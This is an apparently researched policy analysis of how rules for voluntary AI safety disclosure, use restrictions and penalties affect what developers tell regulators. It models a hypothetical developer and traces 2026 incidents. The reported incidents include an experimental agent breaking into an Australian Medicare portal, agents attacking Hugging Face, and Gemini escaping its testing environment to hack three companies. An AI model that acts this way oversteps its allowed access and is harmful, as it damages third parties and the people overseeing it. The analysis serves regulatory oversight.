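| UK, AISI testing | No later reviewer yet | Depends on the access the developer allows | None |

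## Writing the rules for the voluntary stage

In most of these regimes, a reviewer is unlikely to find what a developer withheld, especially if nobody wrote it down. When the chance of discovery was 0.1, Tarn withheld both problem A (the safeguard failure) and problem B (the result that government chemists could help interpret). Rule writers can increase the consequences a developer faces for withholding information or reduce the disadvantages of disclosing it.

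If the law added a penalty of 100 for any problem that a developer knew about and never reported, Tarn's expected cost of silence would rise only from 5 to 15, because the reviewer would still catch it only one time in ten. Disclosing A would still cost 45 and disclosing B 35, so Tarn would withhold both. The penalty alone would have to exceed 300 for Tarn to disclose B and 400 for it to disclose A.

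Suppose instead that a use restriction allows the reviewer to delay the release only if it finds the problem itself. The expected delay then falls from 40 to 4. Disclosing A brings a net loss of 9 (10 for the repair plus 4 for the delay, less 5 for the advice), which is still a larger loss than silence. Disclosing B brings a net gain of 1.

| Rules, at a detection probability of 0.1 | Silence | Disclosing A | Disclosing B | Tarn discloses |
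|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 45 | 35 | nothing |
| Penalty of 100 | 15 | 45 | 35 | nothing |
| Use restriction | 5 | 9 | gain of 1 | B |
| Both | 15 | 9 | gain of 1 | A and B |

With the restriction in place, any penalty above 40 is enough to get Tarn to disclose A, as long as the early report counts as reporting. If Tarn could still face the penalty because it told the testers and not the reviewer, disclosing A would leave it 19 worse off, and it would go back to saying nothing.

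### What to ask for

An open request for anything relevant to safety can bring in information that regulators wouldn't have known to ask for, but it also lets a developer send only flattering results or more documents than officials can review. A fixed list of questions makes companies easier to compare and gaps easier to see. However, the list may miss hazards its writers didn't foresee, and developers may stop testing for anything that isn't on it.

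The most useful single item for a developer to disclose is probably a list of every test it ran, because withholding a result is safest when officials don't know whether the test exists. But some developers will resist providing the list, because a later reviewer could use it to see which results to demand.

Giving officials access to the model lets them check claims but risks a leak. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes joint research that could reduce this risk. CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit software developer, are studying how to test models while the model, the data or the test questions stay confidential. If this works, Tarn could have its model tested without revealing its weights or seeing the government's questions. But a tester who sees only scores may struggle to follow up an odd answer.

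Developers' frank internal judgements are the hardest information to request. Officials could ask for them in conversation, which developers may prefer, but nobody could later establish what a developer had said.

### Who receives it

The reviewer could receive the information directly. This costs little, and the reviewers could give advice knowing what the review will require, but they would carry everything they learned into it. A separate group inside the same agency, like the FDA's for genetic data, would reassure developers somewhat, though both groups would report to the same boss. A separate agency would reassure them more, but it would need a second set of experts, and few governments have enough AI specialists for even one set.

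A compromise would bar officials from reviewing a model they tested in the voluntary stage but let them review other companies' models. To limit the effect of what those officials might tell their colleagues, the reviewer could write down its planned tests before the voluntary stage begins, much as an arbitrator in arb-med seals the award before mediation. This would make it easier to tell what the reviewer would have found without the voluntary disclosure.

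American cyber law takes the opposite approach to separation. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the government must automatically pass reports received through its real-time system to all the appropriate federal agencies. Speed matters during a computer attack, so the Act relies on limiting what those agencies may do with them. The same approach could suit reports of a working jailbreak that affects several companies' models, but it is much less suitable for a safety team's doubts about its own management.

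### What officials may do with it

The 2015 Act covers "cyber threat indicators" (roughly, the technical signs of an attack) and defensive measures against them. No federal, state, tribal or local government may use what a company shares "to regulate, including an enforcement action", the lawful activities of any company, or activities that follow mandatory standards. However, agencies with specific cybersecurity powers may use the information when developing or implementing regulations. A regulator could therefore learn from one company's report that a common defence is weak and require every company to improve it, without punishing the company that reported, although the line between implementing a rule and enforcing it may be unclear.

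In late November 2026 the Act was in force but due to expire on 11 December. Congress had let it lapse during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again early in 2026 (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's defence bill would renew it through 2035. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech. That dispute is unrelated to whether the Act's protections work. Industry groups say a new Treasury clearinghouse for AI-related software flaws depends on those protections.

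Companies need to know that protection will outlast the law or agreement that promised it. Rules for AI should therefore state that information developers submit while the rules are in force stays protected after they expire. The rules should also be public, unlike the terms on "use" under Executive Order 14409.

The 2015 Act would not help Tarn much, because a trick for extracting advice about toxic chemicals is probably not a cyber threat indicator, and an engineer's opinion of the safeguards is certainly not one.

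An older law, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, covers more candid material, including a company's own security tests, risk audits and estimates of its weaknesses. Under the U.S. Code (2024), federal officials may use a voluntary submission only for the Act's purposes, such as analysing threats and issuing warnings, or in criminal investigations, though they may also show it to Congress and its auditors. Nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit if the company submitted it in good faith.

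The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs the programme, added a plainer rule that bars agencies from using the information for "collateral regulatory purposes" without written consent from both the programme's manager and the company (eCFR, *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information*). When it issued the final rule, DHS (2006) said the programme needed rules "as clear and certain as possible", and it made protection hard to lose once a submission had qualified.

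An official who reveals protected information without authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison and removal from the job. But the Act gives companies no right to sue, so they must rely on the government to punish its own staff. The protection also covers only submissions that a company marks correctly and sends to the programme's office or its designees. Designees can work for other agencies, so a report to CAISI could in principle qualify if someone there were one. The AI model would also have to count as critical infrastructure, which is doubtful.

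Members of NIST's AI Consortium, a research group open to companies and other organisations, sign a cooperative research and development agreement that deals with commercial secrets. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* say NIST had sent existing members draft amendments by July 2026, so anyone relying on the older published template should ask for the new text. Applicants get no protection before they sign, because NIST won't treat anything in a letter of interest as proprietary.

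NIST avoids the problem in a template for another consortium by having the parties agree not to exchange proprietary information. That works for research on shared measurement methods, but Tarn couldn't hand over the details of an unreleased model under such a clause. CAISI's testing agreements with developers are separate documents. Even if they protect trade secrets, they would need another clause to restrict how a reviewer may use the information.

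### What the binding review may compel

A use restriction, however well drafted, does not protect information that the reviewer can compel. In Tarn's example, the restriction saves an expected 40 × (1 − q) in delay, which is 36 when q is 0.1 and 2 when q is 0.95. It saves nothing if the reviewer can obtain the complete record, because the reviewer can then find the 12 failures in the test logs whatever Tarn told the testers.

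Both American laws leave such demands intact. According to the U.S. Code, the 2015 Act doesn't affect duties to report under other laws, and agencies may use information they lawfully get another way, even if it duplicates a protected report. The 2002 Act also lets authorities obtain the same information independently, and it doesn't count a voluntary submission as compliance with any duty to report. If an AI law copied that last provision and added a penalty for silence, Tarn would again face the penalty despite reporting A early.

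The rules could let the reviewer compel facts, such as logs, test results and access to the model, while protecting what the developer told the testers about those facts. Tarn would then have to produce the record of its 12 failures, but not its engineers' discussions with officials about how serious the failures were. Exempting everything a developer has volunteered would give complete protection, but it would be a worse rule because Tarn could withhold all its logs from the reviewer by sending them to the testers the day before the review.

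Other investigators could still ask Tarn for its own copy of what it sent to the testers. DHS's rules are meant to prevent this in civil lawsuits by extending the ban on direct use to drafts and copies that the company kept, including its analyses and conclusions. This extension is in tension with the freedom to obtain information independently, and a court might have to decide the boundary between the two.

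A law can also protect information that it requires companies to disclose. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require many companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The rule imposing this requirement is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. In PolicyRisk's summary, governments generally may not use information obtained only from these reports to regulate or penalise a company, unless they expressly let the reports satisfy regulatory duties.

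This arrangement could suit near-misses with AI agents, where officials mainly need to understand what happened. It is less suited to a model awaiting release, because the reviewer must be able to act on what the developer discloses.

### What silence costs

Under the 2015 Act, companies face no penalty or liability for not participating. This keeps participation voluntary, but officials learn only about the problems developers want help with. Closer scrutiny of companies that don't participate, like the AI Office's letters about missing training summaries, takes little effort and requires no proof of wrongdoing, but it doesn't affect a developer that attends every meeting and omits its worst result.

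A penalty for concealment does apply to that developer, if officials can prove what it knew. This gives developers a reason to avoid learning about flaws. Suppose an optional experiment costs Tarn 2, a clean result is worth 5, and there is a 30 per cent chance of finding a flaw like A. With a penalty of 100 and no use restriction, Tarn would hide the flaw if it found one, at an expected cost of 15, so running the experiment has an expected net cost of 3. Tarn cancels the experiment because not running it has an expected cost of only 1.5, since the penalty doesn't apply to a flaw Tarn never knew about.

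Adding the use restriction cuts the cost of a discovered flaw to 9 and the net cost of the experiment to 1.2, so Tarn runs it. If the experiment were slightly more expensive, Tarn wouldn't. A rule-writer who wants a penalty should therefore also require the most important tests, so that a developer can't avoid the penalty by not testing.

The law must also define a known problem. Twelve failures in 100 attempts, confirmed by a second run, could reasonably count as one. One engineer's unease should not, because penalising companies for failing to report it would give them a reason to discourage staff from voicing concerns. The law should also set a deadline for disclosure, since Tarn could otherwise wait until the day the review opens. The deadline should run from the date the problem is confirmed, so that companies have time to check their results.

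### What early disclosure earns

Advice is the easiest reward for the government to offer, but it does little for a developer that already knows how to fix its problem. A smaller fine, as under the EPA's Audit Policy, helps only if the developer expects a fine. Saving time probably matters more to most AI developers than either advice or a smaller fine.

Suppose the reviewer delays a release by 5 instead of 40 when the developer has reported a problem early and repaired it. With the penalty for concealment still in place, Tarn loses 10 by disclosing A, nothing by disclosing B, and 15 by staying silent. It therefore discloses both, and no use restriction is necessary.

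This seems better than a use restriction for problems that a reviewer can check quickly. The reviewer can read Tarn's report, try the jailbreak and see whether the repair works. But the promise is hard to keep because the reviewer has to extend the delay if the repair fails, so Tarn can't be sure of losing only 5. The reviewer could promise a date for its check instead of a date for approval, and it should be able to keep that promise more often.

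The 2015 Act forbids some other rewards. Federal agencies may not base grants, contracts or access to the government's threat information on whether a company shares information. This stops officials from making a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. An AI regulator that wants to offer faster reviews to developers who volunteer would need to guard against the same problem, since a developer that can't wait has little choice about volunteering.

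### The case against protection

Barring a reviewer from acting on what an engineer discloses does the public least harm when officials would never otherwise have heard of the problem. But protecting a report that the reviewer would have received anyway weakens the review for no gain. This is the main reason to keep protection narrow, though industry will usually ask for broader protection. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), the president's proposal for the 2002 Act included only an exemption from public-records requests, and a House committee then added limits on how the information could be used, which industry representatives had sought.

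The most serious objection is that officials may know about a danger and be unable to act. Under the restriction, a reviewer with a detection probability of 0.1 will miss the reported problem nine times in ten and release the model without delay, even though other officials have the report. That is harmless if Tarn's repair works, but nobody with power over the release has checked the repair. The 2015 Act creates no duty to warn anyone or act on what a company shares.

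Companies may also disclose to gain immunity. So far Tarn has repaired whatever it reported, but under the penalty and the restriction together, it could report A and leave it alone. The rule that prompted the report would also remove Tarn's reason to fix the problem. Having escaped the penalty by reporting, Tarn would face an expected loss of only 5 if it left A alone (a one-in-ten chance of the repair and the delay), compared with 9 if it made the repair.

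The remedy is to protect a report only if the developer fixes the problem by a deadline. If Tarn missed the deadline, the reviewer could use the report and Tarn would face the full 50. The testers would have to be allowed to tell the reviewer that the deadline had passed, so the two staffs could not be completely separate.

Protection also reduces public accountability. Under both Acts, agencies must refuse public-records requests for what companies submit, and the 2002 Act also protects the company's identity. Researchers and journalists then can't tell whether a company was candid or whether officials acted on what it submitted. NIST's amended consortium agreement, which concerns research and not testing, limits members' public statements about the consortium to prescribed wording.

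The 2002 Act lets legislators and auditors see the files, which answers part of this objection. Officials could also publish the number and kinds of problems developers reported, and how many the developers fixed. There are so few frontier developers that readers might guess who reported what, so the figures would have to be fairly general. Any AI rule should also preserve legal protections for whistleblowers, as the 2015 Act does.

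### An exception for imminent danger

Most people would accept an exception to a use restriction when lives are at stake. The 2015 Act lets federal officials use shared information to respond to a "specific threat of death", serious bodily harm or serious economic harm, including one from the use of a weapon of mass destruction. They may also use it to prosecute offences arising from such a threat.

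There seems to be no study of how exceptions like this affect candour, but Tarn's example suggests that their breadth matters a good deal. Suppose Tarn is subject to both the penalty and the restriction, and its report on A might trigger an exception that makes the delay of 40 certain. Each percentage point in the chance of triggering the exception adds 0.36 to the expected loss from disclosure, and Tarn withholds A once that chance exceeds one in six. For B the limit is about 44 per cent, because the advice is worth more. A vague exception can therefore lead developers to withhold findings that would never have triggered it.

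A precise exception has a different drawback. If a finding is certain to trigger it, the restriction gives no protection, and developers will disclose an A-type problem only if the penalty for concealing it is above 400, the same as with no restriction. The exception so discourages candour about the most dangerous findings, which officials most need to hear. Fear of causing a catastrophe, and of the lawsuits that would follow, should encourage developers to disclose. But however conscientious they are, it seems sensible to penalise concealing a grave danger more heavily than concealing an ordinary flaw.

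The word "imminent" also fits unreleased models badly. Tarn's 12 failures threaten nobody while the model stays on the developer's servers, and there may be no specific threat until someone tries to misuse it after release. Officials who had to wait until then would act too late. The exception could instead be tied to the release, so that officials could use a protected report if it describes a route to mass casualties and the developer plans to release the model within, say, 30 days without a repair that the testers have confirmed.

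A developer could then keep its protection by making the repair or postponing the release, as officials would want. The exception should also let officials act only against the danger, such as by delaying the release or warning other developers. A fine based on the report would not make the public safer in the weeks before release, and it would give other developers another reason not to disclose. The 2002 Act offers a model for such warnings, since it requires officials who issue them to take steps to protect the source.

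## How to tell whether developers are withholding

Officials could adopt any of these rules and never learn whether it worked, because their files don't include the findings that developers withhold. They have to look for withholding indirectly, as the EPA did when it checked companies' nanomaterial reports against a product database. Evaluators could make four similar comparisons for AI developers, each requiring different data.

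### Voluntary and compelled answers

An evaluator can compare what a developer said about a model voluntarily with what it said about the same model once it had to answer. Suppose a developer called Tarn told government testers in May that its safeguards held in the large majority of attempts. In October the reviewer obtains the test logs, which show 12 failures in 100 attempts. If Tarn ran the test in April, it left out results it already had. If it ran the test in June, its May statement was complete, though it may have been slow to update it.

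The evaluator therefore needs dated copies of both statements, as well as the original logs, because a developer can give the same incomplete account twice. The evaluator should also pick models at random. If officials demand logs only from developers they suspect, they will overestimate how much developers in general withhold.

A use restriction may stop the reviewer from seeing the voluntary file, and therefore from making the comparison. An auditor with no authority over releases could make it instead and publish only the totals.

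The AI Office will soon hold both voluntary and compelled statements about the 2026 incidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission informally in July and received formal questions in November. In the United States, compelled statements mostly go to states. Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53 requires developers to send California quarterly summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. Comparing those summaries with what a developer told CAISI would require state and federal officials to share their files. Reporting deadlines also differ. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, while California and the EU set tiered deadlines based on severity. Two compelled reports on one incident may therefore disagree only because the developer wrote one later.

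### Before and after a change in the law

A researcher could also compare what developers disclosed before and after 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. They would have to account for the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, which probably changed what every developer reported.

The researcher needs a comparison group that the attack affected and the law did not. Few frontier developers stay out of the EU market, so companies unaffected by the law are scarce. Unaffected topics are easier to find, such as near-misses in unreleased models, which the Act may not cover. The researcher could also look at what the same companies told AISI, since no binding review follows those disclosures. If disclosures to AISI and the AI Office rose equally, the attack is the more likely cause. If only disclosures to the AI Office rose, the cause is more likely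 to be the new powers.

This would require dated records from both bodies, sorted into the same categories, from perhaps a year before the change to a year after it. Even then, the researcher might underestimate the law's effect. A company that has written up a finding for Brussels can send the same document to London, and some companies may have changed their habits before August because they knew the date.

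Measuring too soon is another risk. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) checked whether California's data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, complied with a duty to publish figures on the privacy requests they receive. It measured compliance shortly before the duty took effect in July 2025 and again 45 days after. Only 9 per cent of brokers complied fully despite more than three years' notice, but the study acknowledges that some may still have been updating their policies.

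### Counting serious reports separately

Accurate counts of reports can still mislead. In an invented example, a group of developers makes 40 reports in the year before a binding review begins and 60 in the year after.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 40 | 60 |
| Reports of minor problems | 30 | 54 |
| Reports of serious problems | 10 | 6 |
| Serious problems the developers knew about | 12 | 15 |
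| Share of known serious problems reported | 83% | 40% |

Reports of serious problems have fallen by 40 per cent, and the developers are now withholding nine serious problems a year instead of two. The regulator could still truthfully announce that total reporting had risen by half. The developers may be sending more minor reports to look open, as some companies possibly did under the EPA's Audit Policy.

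The fall in reported problems from ten to six doesn't by itself prove withholding. If the developers had known of only seven serious problems in the second year, they would have reported 86 per cent of them, slightly more than before. Officials can find out how many problems developers knew about only by requiring them, or at least a random sample of them, to hand over their records.

Chance also matters with numbers this small. If serious reports arrive at random at an average of ten a year, about one year in eight will have six or fewer. Whoever decides which reports are serious should use a fixed standard and not know which year a report comes from. Otherwise, developers could lower the count just by describing serious problems more mildly.

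From January 2027, California will publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents, according to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53. Unless the report breaks the figures down by severity, readers won't be able to tell whether a rise in reported incidents reflects more candour from developers or just more paperwork.

### Claims and independent tests

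Outside testers can also check a developer's claims by running their own tests, if they have the same version of the model and similar access.

Suppose testers find 20 jailbreaks in Tarn's models, and Tarn had already reported eight of them. If those 20 are typical, Tarn reports about 40 per cent of the jailbreaks that exist. If it has reported 24 in all, there are probably about 60, including about 36 that Tarn hasn't reported. The testers found 12 of those 36. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by counting how many animals they catch twice. The estimated total is likely to be too low, because the jailbreaks that are easiest to find will turn up on both lists.

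It also counts unreported jailbreaks, many of which Tarn may not know about. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. If Anthropic hadn't known about them, it couldn't have withheld them. A test can show that a developer's account was wrong or incomplete, but only the developer's records or a whistleblower can show that the developer knew.

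Under SB 53, officials may have to wait for such a person to come forward. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on media reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

### Tracing an incident: the Medicare portal

After an incident, an evaluator can work out when it happened, when the developer knew about it, and whom the developer told and when. This requires activity logs, internal messages and the records of those who were told. The best-documented case so far is from Australia, where a minister tabled almost 100 pages of government emails and texts in November 2026.

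OpenAI asked an experimental agent without the usual safeguards to research spending on medicines. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, run by Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what followed.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
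| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done for up to 54 days. It found out while reviewing billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack. It then knew for at least 29 days before telling the government, and only that part of the delay could count as withholding. The government then took nine days to get the news to the prime minister's office.

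OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking a finding from such a large review could easily take weeks, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't send a provisional warning. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, more or less conceded this at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying it is better to inform "even with partial information". He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

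OpenAI's account also changed. In its September email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its later public statement, as relayed by IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, or used the word "credentials" differently. An evaluator would need its investigation notes to know.

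However, nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the intrusion before OpenAI wrote to it. OpenAI might have been able to keep the intrusion quiet, but it reported it, although late and clumsily.

In all this, OpenAI was notifying the victim after an incident, not consulting anyone before a release, and it never meant to release the model. Australia also had no binding review of AI models in which the information could have been used, although its government has since considered whether the breach was a crime. The case is good evidence of how slowly a developer can report bad news, but not of whether the prospect of a later review would have made OpenAI report more slowly.

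### Other incidents with a dated trail

Google's Gemini broke into three companies' networks in May 2026 during a test by the security firm Irregular. Irregular told Google only in late July, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google says it informed the three companies and federal authorities, but it confirmed the incidents publicly only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports Google's reasons: the hacks did no harm, and the model stopped once it identified what it had entered. By Google's account, then, it withheld the incidents only from the public. Outsiders can't tell whether it informed the authorities promptly without knowing the date it did so.

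KQED reports that Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI identified its own models as the cause days later. Incident tracing works best for attacks like this one, which someone other than the developer notices. Evaluators can rarely trace incidents that a developer has kept quiet, so the traced cases will probably make developers look more candid than they are.

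Staying silent about such an attack can also be lawful. Pho (2026) writes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials did not think the Hugging Face attack met SB 53's threshold for a report. The article, published by Mission Local, quotes an emergency services official who said so at a hearing in August. Even when an incident qualifies, the state's reporting form must ask when it happened but does not have to ask when the developer discovered it, according to the list of required items reproduced by CounselStack. California could fix that by adding one question. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI itself wants the state to amend the law.

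### What studies of developers have found

No published study appears to isolate how a later binding review affects what AI developers disclose voluntarily. Systematic comparisons of developers' published results with outside tests of the same models are also hard to find. Most of the research concerns public documents.

The best-known early dispute was about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025 and called experimental. About three weeks later, Google published a model card, a summary of the model's abilities and tests. Critics found the card thin, and a group of British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google denied. Later that year, Google DeepMind published a separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required a report on each new frontier model. The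 dispute is therefore mostly of historical interest, and it was never good evidence of what Google had told governments in private.

The most careful measurement of disclosure comes from *Silent Revision* (2026), in which Zhu compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks line by line and checked how well the developers' explanations described the changes. He found 392 material changes in revisions that came with some explanation. For 64 per cent of them, a reader couldn't have told from the explanation what had changed and in which direction. For 30 per cent, the explanation didn't mention the change even in general terms. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

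Developers' explanations failed to identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment, against 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. But they had published the new texts, so a patient reader could find the changes. The developers were describing the changes favourably more than hiding them, and Zhu doesn't infer intent. Language models did much of the coding of these changes, and no person other than Zhu coded them independently.

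Zhu also split the revisions at 1 January 2026, when SB 53 began requiring developers to justify material changes. The share of changes that readers couldn't identify was 60 per cent before that date and 67 per cent after. He draws no causal conclusion, because there were three revisions before the date, five after and no unaffected group for comparison. A developer can also comply by explaining why it revised a framework without listing each change, so there was little reason to expect a large effect.

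In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) scored the documentation of 50 models against a checklist they had devised. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic covered about 80 per cent of it, while most providers covered less than 60 per cent. The largest gaps concerned deception, hallucination and child safety. As with the hazard studies missing from the nanomaterial reports, a gap may only mean that nobody ran the test.

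### Other reasons for silence

An evaluator who proves that a developer withheld something still has to work out why. Fear of a later review is one of several possible reasons, and some of the others leave a different pattern.

A company protecting trade secrets will leave details out of public documents but may give them to officials in confidence. Charnock and colleagues point out that figures on computing power could alert competitors to a new training run. A developer may similarly withhold details of a flaw for security, though this reason should weaken once it has fixed the flaw. OpenAI's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes, lets the company redact or summarise results to protect either intellectual property or safety. This is reasonable but broad enough to let the company withhold an embarrassing result.

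A developer that is merely rushing to release a model is likely to omit good results about as often as bad ones, so haste is a poor explanation if nearly all the missing results are bad. If a company didn't know about a finding, its records from before the date it says it found out should contain no trace of it. Ignorance explains the first weeks of the Medicare case and probably most of Google's delay, since Google depended on Irregular to tell it.

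Fear of litigation is the hardest motive to tell apart from fear of a regulator, because the same admission can help both a plaintiff and an official. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that developers may rationally break AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data. The penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, while full disclosure could expose them to much more expensive copyright or privacy claims. An evaluator might separate the two fears by looking at places where a law keeps volunteered information out of private lawsuits but lets regulators use it. If developers still disclose little there, litigation is probably not the main reason.

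Governments sometimes ask for silence, as the White House did when it wanted to test new models before AISI could. In a smaller example from the Australian documents, Services Australia's chief information security officer wrote during the agency's investigation that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to make anything about the breach public without mutual consent. Anyone judging OpenAI's candour by its public statements that week would have needed to know about that message.
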